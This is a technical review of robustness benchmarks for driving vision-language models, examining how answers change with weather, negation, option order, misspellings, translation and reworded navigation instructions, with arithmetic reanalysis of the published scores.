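A model may give paraphrases the same answer because it interprets the question correctly, or because its answers depend little on the image. To test the second possibility, Gangisetty and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the image. They added fog and rain to clear scenes using physical models of how weather degrades an image, and added snow using the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then measured how often a model's answer changed between the clear and altered versions of a scene.

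Moondream changed its answer for 13.4% of the pairs, InternVL3 for 27.9%, SmolVLM for 28.1%, LLaVA-OV for 32.6%, Qwen2.5-VL for 34.2% and PaliGemma for 39.3%. On average, answers changed more often with fog and rain (about 33% each) than with snow (26%).

The paper treats a higher figure as better and describes the overall level as modest. But the measure counts every change in a model's answer, whether or not the correct answer changed. Fog can change whether the headlights should be on, but not whether a traffic light is red. If the correct answer changes for 35% of the pairs, a perfect model would score 35%, and PaliGemma's 39.3% would include changes it should not have made. A model that answered at random would score about 50%. The main text doesn't report how often the correct answer changed, so readers can't tell how far any model was from the ideal. Snow images are also less reliable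 because an image generator can alter small objects as well as the weather.

The phrasing of a question affected Moondream's answers about as much as the weather did, or more. Its answers differed in 13.4% of comparisons between clear and bad weather. If the paraphrase score measures pairwise agreement, they differed in 20% of comparisons between wordings. If the score instead measures identical answers across three wordings, they differed in about 13% of those comparisons, because two of the three pairs disagree whenever one answer differs from the other two. For the other five models, the weather had more effect than the phrasing.

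### Negated questions

Negation accuracy on the weather questions was 73.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and between 36.6% and 52.2% for the other five models, which Gangisetty and colleagues describe as near chance. Models described this way can behave differently from one another, and simple arithmetic helps to distinguish these behaviors.

A model can get a negated question right in two ways: by answering the original correctly and reversing its answer, or by answering the original wrongly and keeping its answer. So:

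negation accuracy = *R* + *K*

*R* is the share of questions that the model first answered correctly and then reversed, and *K* is the share it first answered wrongly and then kept. A model that ignores "not" never reverses an answer, so *R* is zero and its negation accuracy is 100% minus its ordinary accuracy. A model that always reverses its answer has the same accuracy on original and negated questions. The table compares the reported scores with what each model would have scored by ignoring "not". The comparison assumes that the original and negated questions cover the same scenes and that unclear answers are rare.

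| Model | Weather: if it ignored "not" | Weather: reported | Junctions: if it ignored "not" | Junctions: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream | 39.9% | 36.6% | 63.8% | 54.0% |
| SmolVLM | 33.3% | 43.2% | 27.9% | 50.3% |
| PaliGemma | 33.3% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.8% | 73.4% | 21.2% | 56.8% |
| InternVL3 | 24.2% | 52.2% | 27.9% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA-OV | 21.7% | 44.2% | 28.2% | 40.6% |

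On the weather questions, Moondream scores slightly below what a model that ignores "not" would score. LLaVA-OV's reported score is similar, at 44.2%, but it would have scored only 21.7% by ignoring "not", so it must have reversed its answer on at least 22% of the questions. The word "not" clearly affected its answers, though often not in the right way. Qwen2.5-VL's 73.4% is close to its ordinary accuracy of 76.2%, as one would expect from a model that nearly always reverses its answer.

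A model can also score near 50% by giving every negated question the same answer. "Yes" was the correct answer to about 46% of the original weather questions, so a model that answered no to every negated one would score 46%, and one that always answered yes would score 54%. SmolVLM, LLaVA-OV and PaliGemma all score within three points of 46%, and InternVL3 scores within two points of 54%. A model would score 50% if it guessed randomly, or if it handled "not" correctly in half of the questions and ignored it in the other half, whatever its accuracy on the original questions.

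These possibilities have different remedies. If a model always gives the same answer, a developer might correct that bias directly, while a model that understands only some negated sentences needs better training on negation. The published averages are not enough to tell which problem a model has. It would help a lot to know how often each model said yes to negated questions and how often it reversed its original answer.

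Chance is an even worse baseline for the nuScenes questions. "Yes" was correct for only about a quarter of the originals, so it is correct for about three-quarters of the negated forms. A model that always answered yes to the negated forms would score about 75%, which is higher than any of the six models scored. Moondream was wrong on 63.8% of the original questions, so it would have scored 63.8% on the negated forms by repeating its answers. Its actual score of 54.0% is therefore no evidence that it understood the negation, although Gangisetty and colleagues describe that score as above chance.

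Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.8% on the negated nuScenes questions, far below its ordinary accuracy of 78.8%. It could reverse its answers about the weather, but this ability did not carry over to junctions. Its paraphrase consistency also fell sharply there, so it would be worth checking both kinds of rewording before attributing the errors to the model.

### What "no" means after a negated question

The calculations so far take the benchmark's labels as correct. Those labels are based on reading "Should the driver not turn on the headlights?" as "Is it right to leave the headlights off?" On that reading, "yes" is the correct answer at noon, but English speakers do not always mean the question that way.

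Some people choose "yes" or "no" to match the full sentence the word stands for. At noon they would reply "No, the driver should not", and on a dark street "Yes, the driver should." Their advice is correct in both scenes, but a program that reads only the first word marks it wrong. French and German have separate words, "si" and "doch", for contradicting a negative, and Japanese speakers commonly say "yes" to agree with one.

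"Should the driver not turn on the headlights?" can also be a suggestion, meaning the same as "Shouldn't the driver turn on the headlights?" Someone who reads it this way answers yes on a dark street and no at noon.

Both interpretations lead to the same answers as the original question, so adopting either would reverse every label in the benchmark. Moondream's 36.6% would become 63.4%, close to its ordinary accuracy of 60.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL's 73.4% would become 26.6%. A yes-or-no test cannot distinguish a model that takes the question as a suggestion from one that overlooks "not", because both give the same answers.

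How much this matters depends on how people would answer, and the main text gives no human score for the negated questions. If people split evenly between the two conventions, they would score about as badly as the models even though they understood every question. I expect people to agree more on plain factual questions, such as "Is it true that no pedestrian is present?", than on questions with "should".

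Asking for a full-sentence answer would remove most of the doubt, and so would a question without "not", such as "Should the driver leave the headlights off?"

For a selection of failures, Gangisetty and colleagues asked four of the models for a short explanation along with the yes or no. They found that the models often treated a negated question like the original, which supports the view that some models overlook "not". The researchers don't report in the main text how often this happened, or how often a "wrong" answer came with correct advice.

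Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, used a less ambiguous question, asking whether an object visible in a photograph was absent. On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the small model SmolVLM2-500M wrongly answered yes every time, while a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 14% of the time. Because the correct answer was always "no", a model that says yes to everything gets the same score as one that misunderstands absence. The test needs matching questions about objects that really are absent to distinguish the two.

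The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the accuracy of text-only models differs greatly depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". For a driving model, the two forms would be "Is the junction unsafe to enter?" and "Is the junction not safe to enter?" The driving benchmark uses only one negated form per question, so it cannot show how much a result depends on that choice.

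### Negation in everyday images

Two benchmarks from 2025 test negation without relying on yes-or-no answers. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate questions from 20 existing datasets, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question has two options, the original correct answer and an incorrect one, and negation swaps which is right. In the book example the options are two authors' names, so the answer can't be an ambiguous "no." The team checked 100 of the 7,379 questions by hand and found that 97 were correctly negated.

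The best of 20 models, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. It would have scored 7.8% on the negated questions if it had ignored "not", so it took account of the negation in most cases. On average, the models' accuracy fell by 29.7 percentage points. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge. This human score, which the driving benchmark lacks, shows that the questions are answerable as labeled.

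Zhang and colleagues also saw hints that medium-sized models do worse on negated questions than small ones, while the largest do better again. Their explanation is that a small model that ignores "not" still gets some negated questions right because it was wrong about the originals. As models grow, they answer more of the originals correctly, so ignoring "not" makes them get more of the negated versions wrong. Scores rise again only once the models are large enough to handle negation. The six driving results cannot confirm this pattern, because the models come from different families and none has more than 8 billion parameters.

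*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, which tests CLIP and similar models. Instead of writing answers, these models convert an image and a caption into vectors and measure how well the two match. In one NegBench task, the model must choose the correct description of an image from four captions, such as "This image includes a dog but not a cat." Most models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and the highest score was 39%. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was a plain negation. Larger versions did no better.

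Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias, because the models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. In the driving study, the term means saying yes too often. The two biases can look like opposites. In NegBench, a biased model often picks "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, because the caption mentions the right animal.

NegBench is therefore weak evidence about driving VLMs. Many driving VLMs use a CLIP-style image encoder, but they process questions with a language model, which can handle "not" in ways that CLIP's text encoder cannot. NegVQA is more relevant because the models it tests generate answers, as driving VLMs do. It also suggests that the problem is not specific to road scenes.

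### Newer models

Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, tested newer open models on NegVQA. With a plain prompt, InternVL3-8B scored 65.1%, Qwen3-VL-8B 70.6% and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B 73.2%. LLaVA-OneVision2-8B matches the 2025 result of Qwen2-VL-72B with about a ninth of the parameters. InternVL3-8B is also one of the six driving models, and its score here is well above the 52.2% and 54.0% it scored on negated driving questions. The ambiguity of "no", harder images or different subject matter could each explain part of that gap.

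The team also wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without using the words "not", "no" or "without". Qwen3-VL-8B dropped to 50.5% on these, and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. InternVL3-8B barely changed, at 63.8%. A model that scores well on explicit negation may therefore still answer wrongly when a passenger asks which lanes are "free of" cyclists.

More recent commercial models also have trouble with negation, at least in open-ended questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is the color of the clean shirt?" and then "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" They counted how often a model that had answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second. On two sets of visual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39% and 43% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 26% and 31%. The open model Gemma 3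 27B did slightly better than both, at 23% and 28%.

Repeating the answer is a clear error here, since any other color would do. But few people would ask such a question, and a model may treat "not" as a slip and answer what the user seems to want. People in a car usually have a clearer reason to use negation, as in "Is the left lane not closed?" Yoon and colleagues also found that the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the same holds for driving questions, a model could be most likely to miss a "not" when it is most confident in its answer to the original question.

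None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and the results for newer models don't come from road scenes. Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that has since had a successor, achieved the best negation score in the driving benchmark, 73.4% on weather questions.

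## Reordered options, misspelled questions and translated questions

A paraphrase can change a question's meaning without the writer noticing. Shuffling the answer options, misspelling a few words lightly, or translating the question carries less of this risk. Shuffling keeps every word, a light misspelling leaves the question readable, and a bilingual reader can check a translation. Shuffling is the safest of the three, although it can still change the meaning if one option refers to the others, as "none of the above" does.

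### Shuffled options in FutureVQA

Chang and colleagues built FutureVQA, a set of about 2,700 questions on driving videos. Five annotators wrote the questions and correct answers, GPT-4o added plausible wrong options, and annotators checked that only one option was right. The benchmark mainly tests whether models can predict what a scene will look like up to 12 seconds later. In the consistency test, however, the models see the image the question is about rather than having to predict it.

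Each question has four options, which a program shuffles before every round. The model gets credit only if it picks the correct option in all rounds. This is strict accuracy applied to the order of the options instead of the wording of the question. The number of rounds, four, appears in the paper's discussion of the results but not next to the scores.

The table shows six of the models. The last column is a calculation explained below.

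| Model | One round | Every round | Drop (points) | Every round, if all errors were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 10.0 | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4% | 58.1% | 7.3 | 54.0% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 60.9% | 41.2% | 19.7 | 48.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 23.8 | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 41.8% | 18.7% | 23.1 | 22.7% |

The score of an older model, Qwen-VL-7B, fell from 24.6% to 4.6%, but its scores partly reflect how it formatted its answers. The scoring accepted "A", "A: Yellow" and "Yellow", but marked "The answer is A" as wrong.

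Chang and colleagues also list paraphrases among the changes that should not change an answer. They report no results for paraphrases, so FutureVQA provides evidence only about the order of options.

### Guessing or sensitivity to order

A drop in accuracy from one round to several doesn't by itself show that option order matters, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right once but rarely four times in a row.

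Chang and colleagues use the model's answer probabilities to distinguish sensitivity to option order from guessing. Shuffling the options shifts the probabilities if the model is sensitive to order, but they stay nearly equal if it is guessing.

They do not report these probabilities or any flip rates, and they interpret the drop in accuracy in two different ways. When defining the measures, they say the drop is consistent with shifts in probability "rather than uniform guessing." When discussing the results, they attribute most of it to random guessing because the drop grows with the number of options and rounds. Results typically varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points when they repeated the set of four rounds, and they attribute this much smaller variation to sensitivity to order.

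A simple model helps to check the second interpretation. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Then:

accuracy in one round = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

accuracy in all four rounds = *k* + (1 − *k*)/256

GPT-4o's 76.2% in one round implies that *k*, the share of questions it answers without guessing, is 68.3%. It should therefore score 68.4% over four rounds, but it scored 66.1%. Guessing could account for 7.8 of the 10.1 points it lost and 15.4 of the 23.8 points CogVLM lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from questions on which a model rules out two options and guesses between the other two, since it would be right half the time in one round but only one time in 16 over four rounds. LLaVA-Video lost less than the calculation predicts, so on some questions it must pick the same wrong option whatever the order.

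Even a perfect match would not prove that a model was guessing. A model that picks option A whenever it doesn't know the answer is also right a quarter of the time, because each shuffle puts the correct option in a random position. Over four rounds, it scores the same as a guesser, but its answers depend entirely on the order of the options.

If the model samples its answers, repeating the question without shuffling the options would distinguish a model that guesses from one that is swayed by their order, because only the guessing model's answers would vary. With greedy decoding, nearly any change in the answer after a shuffle is caused by the new order.

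Accuracy can remain stable even when many individual answers change, so the small variation between repeated sets of rounds is also weak evidence that order matters little. *DriveCritic* (2025) shows this in a driving task where a VLM judges which of two planned paths is better. When the two paths swapped places in the prompt, the best model repeated its judgment for only 81.8% of the pairs, yet the accuracy of the VLM-based judges remained stable. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of questions in Vietnamese, found that one shuffle of the options changed average accuracy by only 0.33 points. It took this as a sign that models are not very sensitive to order, but that conclusion is uncertain without a count of changed answers.

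### Tuning on descriptions of the future

Chang and colleagues propose a training method, FutureAgent, to improve both prediction and consistency. A pretrained model first describes real frames from later in a video. A copy of the model then receives only the preceding five seconds and learns to produce the same descriptions. A frame Δ*t* seconds ahead has a training weight of 2^(−Δ*t*), so later frames count for less. When the tuned model answers a question about a future moment, it first describes the scene step by step up to that moment. The method needs no human labels, and training took about 140 GPU hours on 84,000 frames.

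The descriptions contain no answer options, so any effect on shuffled options is indirect. The measured effect was small:

| Language model in the VLM | One round | Every round | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-Yi-34B, before tuning | 73.5% | 63.5% | 10.0 |
| Hermes-Yi-34B, after tuning | 72.3% | 64.0% | 8.3 |
| Qwen-VL-32B, before tuning | 64.5% | 51.4% | 13.1 |
| Qwen-VL-32B, after tuning | 62.7% | 52.1% | 10.6 |

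The drops here are calculated from the two accuracy columns. For the Hermes-Yi model, the paper prints 10.5 and 7.8 instead of 10.0 and 8.3, which makes the improvement look like 2.7 points when it was 1.7. (It also gives GPT-4o's drop as 11.1 points instead of 10.1.)

In both cases, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy in a single round fell, by 1.2 and 1.8 points. The scores over all rounds rose by 0.5 and 0.7 points, or roughly 14 and 19 questions out of 2,700. These gains are within or close to the variation the team saw when it repeated the rounds. The method improved prediction, its main target, by more. On questions about the scene 12 seconds ahead, the Hermes-Yi model's score over all rounds rose from 38.1% to 43.6%.

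### Order and labels in other benchmarks

*Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (2025) applies a similar rule to short driving videos, half of which show crashes or near-crashes. The test puts the correct answer in each position once instead of shuffling the options at random, so a model that always picks the same letter fails every question. All 14 models lost between 9.3 and 25.6 points of accuracy under this rule.

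The stricter score also changed the gaps between models. Qwen2-VL-72B was 5.9 points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter version in a single round, but 18 points ahead when each model had to be right in every position. A developer choosing between them on single-round accuracy would have underestimated the larger model's advantage.

Newer models are less sensitive to the order of the options, but it still changes some of their answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models on general multiple-choice questions, most of them without images. Each model saw every question with the options in six orders, and the paper counted a flip if the model chose an option with different content at least once. ChatGPT 5.5 flipped on 9% of the questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%. In the Qwen3.5-VL family, the 27-billion-parameter model flipped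 on 27% and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, on 79%.

Paruchuri and colleagues also ran the control that FutureVQA lacks. They asked two Gemini models the same questions six times in one fixed order, with the sampling temperature at zero to minimize random variation. On one set of difficult text questions, order accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. The rest would have occurred without any shuffling, so a raw flip rate can overstate the effect of order by a third or more.

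The formatting of the options can also change a model's score, even when their order is controlled. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, rotated the options to cancel out order effects and then wrote the same questions in 48 formats. They varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label, and the separator between options. On one set of questions about everyday photographs, LLaVA-OV ranked second-lowest or first of seven models depending on the format, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points.

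That was the worst case. On a different set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% across the formats, and GPT-5.2-mini from 67.6% to 71.8%. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how software splits text into tokens. In some formats, it joins the bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the letter A the model is supposed to output never appears as a separate token in the prompt.

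Passengers don't ask multiple-choice questions, so these results matter mostly for benchmarks and for prompts that developers write. They are also a poor substitute for testing paraphrases. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), shuffling the options changed 40% to 99% of the answers, while rewording the question left most answers unchanged. The highest figure overstates the effect of order, because the model often switched to a filler option that the test had added. A driving VLM could also pass a test with reworded questions and fail one with shuffled options, or the reverse.

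### Misspellings and translations

*AUTOTRUST* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, assessed the trustworthiness of six models on driving scenes. It changed the language of the question to test robustness, one of its five dimensions of trustworthiness. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6, were general-purpose VLMs, and the other four had been tuned on driving data.

The language test used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from DriveLM. A GPT model translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, and the team added misspellings to the English versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

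| Model | English | Misspelled English | Chinese | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.72 | 77.69 | 74.87 | 78.15 | 76.67 | 77.44 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 73.59 | 73.08 | 68.46 | 71.28 | 62.82 | 46.41 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 68.46 | 68.21 | 26.80 | 40.26 | 22.54 | 26.12 |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 62.82 | 58.46 | 31.79 | 62.05 | 41.45 | 33.85 |
| Dolphins | 27.69 | 31.54 | 41.79 | 26.47 | 21.03 | 21.03 |
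| EM-VLM4AD | 20.00 | 19.74 | 22.56 | 23.85 | 20.51 | 23.08 |

Misspellings had little effect on average accuracy. The English scores are consistent with a set of 390 questions, which would make DriveLM-Agent's drop of 0.25 points a net loss of one question. The largest drop was 4.4 points, for DriveLM-Challenge.

The misspellings may have been too easy a test, however. In the published example, the question "What is the status of the truck?" and all four options are spelled correctly. The errors are in the standard instruction between them, to select "tihe" correct answer "frome tihe" options. A model can ignore that instruction and still answer. Misspelling "truck" or "moving" would have been a harder test, and more like a request that a passenger types in a hurry.

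Translation lowered some models' accuracy much more. DriveLM-Agent fell from 68.46% in English to 26.80% in Chinese, about the same as guessing among four options. At least 41% of its answers must have changed from right to wrong. GPT-4o-mini stayed between 74.87% and 78.72% in all six versions.

EM-VLM4AD was almost as stable as GPT-4o-mini, but its scores were low in every language, ranging from 19.74% to 23.85%. Comparing only the changes between languages would make the two models look about equally good. Dolphins scored 14 points higher in Chinese than in English, but it is unlikely that it understood Chinese better. A change in which option letter it chose most often could produce the same gain.

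These averages also don't show how many individual answers changed. GPT-4o-mini could have gotten its English and Chinese scores while being right in both languages on only 54% of the questions, although the true figure is probably much higher.

Some of the translations also changed the meaning. In the published example, one option for the truck's status is "standing," but the Chinese and Spanish versions use words that mean "parked." A truck waiting at a red light is standing but not parked, so a model that understood the Chinese question perfectly could reject the option marked as correct. Such errors could explain part of the smaller drops, but they cannot explain why DriveLM-Agent fell by more than 40 points, because GPT-4o-mini answered the same translations and lost less than four.

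### What tuning on English may have cost

Hua and colleagues suggest that tuning a capable model only on English driving tasks could reduce its ability in other languages. This is plausible, since training on a narrow task can weaken skills the task doesn't use. DriveLM-Agent was trained for ten passes on English driving questions from the same dataset as the test questions, so its English score also benefited from familiar phrasing.

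But DriveLM-Agent may not have been able to read Chinese. Its language model is Flan-T5, a further-trained version of Google's T5. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, the model's vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces comes from English, German, French and Romanian text, so it can process only a fixed set of languages. Most Chinese, Hindi and Arabic characters fall outside this vocabulary, and the software replaces them with a token that stands for unknown text. DriveLM-Agent would then have had little information besides the image and the option letters.

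The scores fit this explanation. DriveLM-Agent did best in Spanish (40.26%), the only one of the four languages that uses the Latin alphabet and shares many word pieces with French and Romanian. It scored between 22.54% and 26.80% in the other three.

DriveLM-Challenge is further evidence that tuning on English does not generally reduce accuracy in other languages. It learned from the same English driving questions but started from a different model, LLaMA-Adapter V2, and its accuracy in Spanish was within a point of its accuracy in English. In Chinese and Arabic, its accuracy fell by about half. It is unclear whether tuning caused that drop, because the study did not test the original models before tuning. For any model whose vocabulary covers the language, asking the same translated questions before and after tuning would show whether tuning caused the drop.

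### Newer base models

Developers now have base models that cover languages other than English much better. The driving model in *VGGDrive* (2026), for example, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which comes from a family trained on English, Chinese and other languages, so a vocabulary without Chinese characters is no longer an obstacle. VLMs in general still have more difficulty with less widely used languages, according to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025).

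A multilingual base model does not guarantee a multilingual driving system. The closest evidence comes from simulated robot arms. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) translated instructions such as "turn on the stove" into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic and gave them to vision-language-action models trained on English instructions. One model, based on Qwen3-VL, completed 95.3% of its tasks in English and 89.1% in Chinese, but only 62.3% in French and 59.3% in Arabic.

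The drop was much larger when the robot could not infer the task from the scene. One group of tasks uses nearly the same objects and layout throughout, so the robot has to rely on the instruction. On these tasks, the Qwen3-VL model succeeded 97.5% of the time in English, 95.5% in Chinese, 10.5% in French and 5% with no instruction. French instructions therefore helped only slightly, even though the base model had multilingual training. This result supports the concern about English-only tuning better than DriveLM-Agent's scores do.

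In a different group of tasks, another model, OpenVLA-OFT, lost at most two points in any language. It lost only one point when given no instruction, so its stability came from inferring the task from the scene.

Chen and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training the Qwen3-VL model on translated questions about everyday images alongside the robot tasks, and by adding a penalty that pulled its internal representation of each translation toward that of the English original. Its average success rate rose to 89.5% in French and 90.8% in Arabic, and stayed at 95.3% in English.

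A comparable test for driving would need places where the car could follow any of several instructions, such as a crossroads with three open exits. On a road with no turnoffs, a car that ignores a passenger's instruction in French to keep going will still appear to follow it.

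## Reworded route instructions in simulated driving

In ICR-Drive, Hamid and colleagues repeatedly ran two language-guided driving models on the same simulated routes, changing only the navigation instructions. Paraphrased instructions lowered both models' scores on short routes. On longer routes, they lowered one model's score and raised the other's. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the wording, because the simulator doesn't repeat a drive exactly and the study doesn't report how much scores vary when the route and instructions stay the same.

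### Routes, models and scores

The drives take place in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced it, describes digital towns with buildings, vehicles, pedestrians and street signs, where researchers can set the weather and time of day. The experiment is a closed-loop test, meaning that the model's output moves the car and so changes what the car's sensors record next.

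Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LMDrive*, built the LangAuto benchmark on CARLA. LangAuto guides the car only with sentences, such as "Next T-junction, turn left", whereas earlier CARLA benchmarks used coded commands or target points. It updates the sentences according to the car's position. Hamid and colleagues used two of its tracks. Routes on the Tiny track are shorter than 150 meters and average five instructions, while those on the full track are longer than 500 meters and average 20.

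LangAuto uses three scores from CARLA's public leaderboard:

- Route Completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The drive ends early if the car strays too far from the route.
- The Infraction Score starts at 1, and each collision or traffic violation multiplies it by a factor below 1.
- The Driving Score is the product of the two. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines it for each route separately, and the benchmark then averages over routes.

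The models are LMDrive, from the same paper as LangAuto, and BEVDriver, which Winter, Azer and Flohr (2025) trained largely on LMDrive's data. In both, a language model receives the instruction along with camera and laser-scanner data and predicts a few points for the car to drive through. Simple controllers convert these points into steering, throttle and braking. BEVDriver first merges its sensor data into a top-down view of the surroundings.

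### Rewriting the instructions

Hamid and colleagues prepared the new instructions before the drives, using eight templates for each kind of rewording. Paraphrases keep any distance stated in the original, while vague versions can drop it.

Noise includes changes to capitalization and punctuation as well as misspellings. For "Proceed ahead and make a left turn," the noisy versions include "TURN LEFT AHEAD" and "turm left at the junciton." Both are also shorter than the original, so a change in driving could come from the shorter command instead of the noise.

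The team also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions. The prompt defined each kind of rewording and asked for the same instruction file with only the text changed. The team applied the prompt once for each kind, which suggests GPT-4o produced one version per route rather than eight.

Instructions that contradict the route, which are not paraphrases, lowered every Driving Score.

To train LMDrive, Shao and colleagues had ChatGPT write eight phrasings of each instruction. Their lists include both "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" and ICR-Drive's paraphrase, "Just up ahead, take a left." The original instructions are therefore not a standard wording that the models follow best. If the original is just one of several phrasings used in training, some paraphrases should produce better driving and others worse.

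### Scores with reworded instructions

The table gives the Driving Scores. Each pair shows the result with templates first and with GPT-4o second.

| Model and track | Original | Paraphrase | Vague | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, Tiny | 70.40 | 55.46 / 53.04 | 55.22 / 36.63 | 56.03 / 55.21 |
| BEVDriver, Tiny | 70.20 | 61.22 / 61.31 | 60.44 / 60.58 | 69.67 / 68.24 |
| LMDrive, full | 35.63 | 40.75 / 43.61 | 28.54 / 29.51 | 45.07 / 30.59 |
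| BEVDriver, full | 48.90 | 43.31 / 41.25 | 31.25 / 34.33 | 42.78 / 46.18 |

On the Tiny track, template paraphrases lowered LMDrive's score by 14.9 points and BEVDriver's by 9.0. On the full track, they lowered BEVDriver's score by 5.6 points but raised LMDrive's by 5.1. GPT-4o paraphrases changed each score in the same direction as the template paraphrases, and the resulting scores were within three points of the template scores.

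The effect of noise was less predictable. On the full track, the template version raised LMDrive's score by 9.44 points, and the GPT-4o version lowered it by 5.04.

Vague wording produced the clearest result, with the lowest score of the three kinds of rewording in all eight comparisons, although sometimes by less than a point. The score with the original wording doesn't affect this result, because the comparisons are only between reworded instructions.

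Hamid and colleagues attribute LMDrive's gain from the GPT-4o paraphrases to its low starting score. They suggest that on hard routes, where the model often fails, a new wording occasionally happens to guide it better. This is possible, but they don't test it, and the gain may be partly due to chance.

### How a small difference grows

In one pair of drives that Hamid and colleagues illustrate, the car made the intended turn with both the original instruction and its paraphrase, but the timing and path of the turn differed. Such a difference can affect the rest of the drive in a closed-loop test, though it wouldn't matter in a test with still photographs, where each question starts afresh. At 30 kilometers per hour, a car that starts its turn half a second late is about four meters farther along. It may miss a gap in oncoming traffic, wait, and then meet a red light it would otherwise have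 avoided.

Errors also accumulate over a series of instructions. Suppose that a route has *n* equally long stretches with one instruction each, and that the car has a probability *q* of failing on any stretch, which ends the drive. The average Route Completion is then:

completion = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *q*)ᵏ, with the sum over *k* from 1 to *n*

With *q* = 9%, this gives 76% for five instructions and 43% for 20. With the original wording, LMDrive actually scored 74.9% on the Tiny track and 44.3% on the full track, so it appears to fail at about the same rate on both and to score lower on the full track mainly because the routes are longer.

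Solving the same formula for *q* gives an estimate from each reported completion figure. The next table lists these estimates for the template paraphrases.

| Model and track | Completion, original | Implied *q* | Completion, paraphrase | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, Tiny | 74.9% | 9.5% | 59.6% | 16.8% |
| LMDrive, full | 44.3% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 7.7% |
| BEVDriver, Tiny | 81.3% | 6.8% | 69.4% | 12.0% |
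| BEVDriver, full | 59.7% | 5.2% | 45.2% | 8.4% |

Paraphrasing raised BEVDriver's failure rate per instruction on both tracks, by five points on one and three on the other. A three-point increase is small for a single instruction, but over 20 instructions it lowered the model's completion by more than 14 points.

The LMDrive results conflict. On the Tiny track, paraphrasing seems to have raised the failure rate by about seven percentage points per instruction. A similar increase on the full track would have cut completion to about 26%, but completion rose to 47.8%. Hamid and colleagues used the same templates on both tracks, so the paraphrases probably don't explain the difference. The tracks may include different maneuvers, and real failures don't follow the simple formula behind the 26% estimate. One of LMDrive's scores may also have been unusually high or low by chance.

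### What a fixed seed controls

For each route, Hamid and colleagues kept the map, weather, traffic density and random seed the same. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so fixing it should, for example, produce the same traffic at the start. They conclude that differences in performance are "more directly attributable" to the wording. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a fixed seed doesn't make CARLA repeat a drive exactly.

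Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran six simple scenes 1,000 times each with a fixed time step. Vehicles strayed from their average path by up to 7 centimeters when they didn't collide and by up to 59 centimeters after a collision. One likely cause is that the computer runs calculations in parallel and doesn't always finish them in the same order. Variation increased when the processors were heavily loaded. This may be relevant to ICR-Drive, whose tests all ran on a computer with a single graphics card.

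A difference of a few centimeters can change the outcome of a simulated drive. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) tested a driving model that takes no verbal instructions, using the same version of CARLA as ICR-Drive. They ran each of 128 scenarios ten times, and the number of infractions varied between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%). In one scenario, the car met another vehicle at a four-way stop and sometimes passed safely, sometimes collided, and sometimes got stuck facing the other vehicle.

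*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later paper by the same team (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin), tested a newer version of CARLA on 220 routes of about 150 meters, roughly the length of those on the Tiny track. On 43.6% of the routes, the infractions varied across ten identically configured runs. In nearly every case, the runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings.

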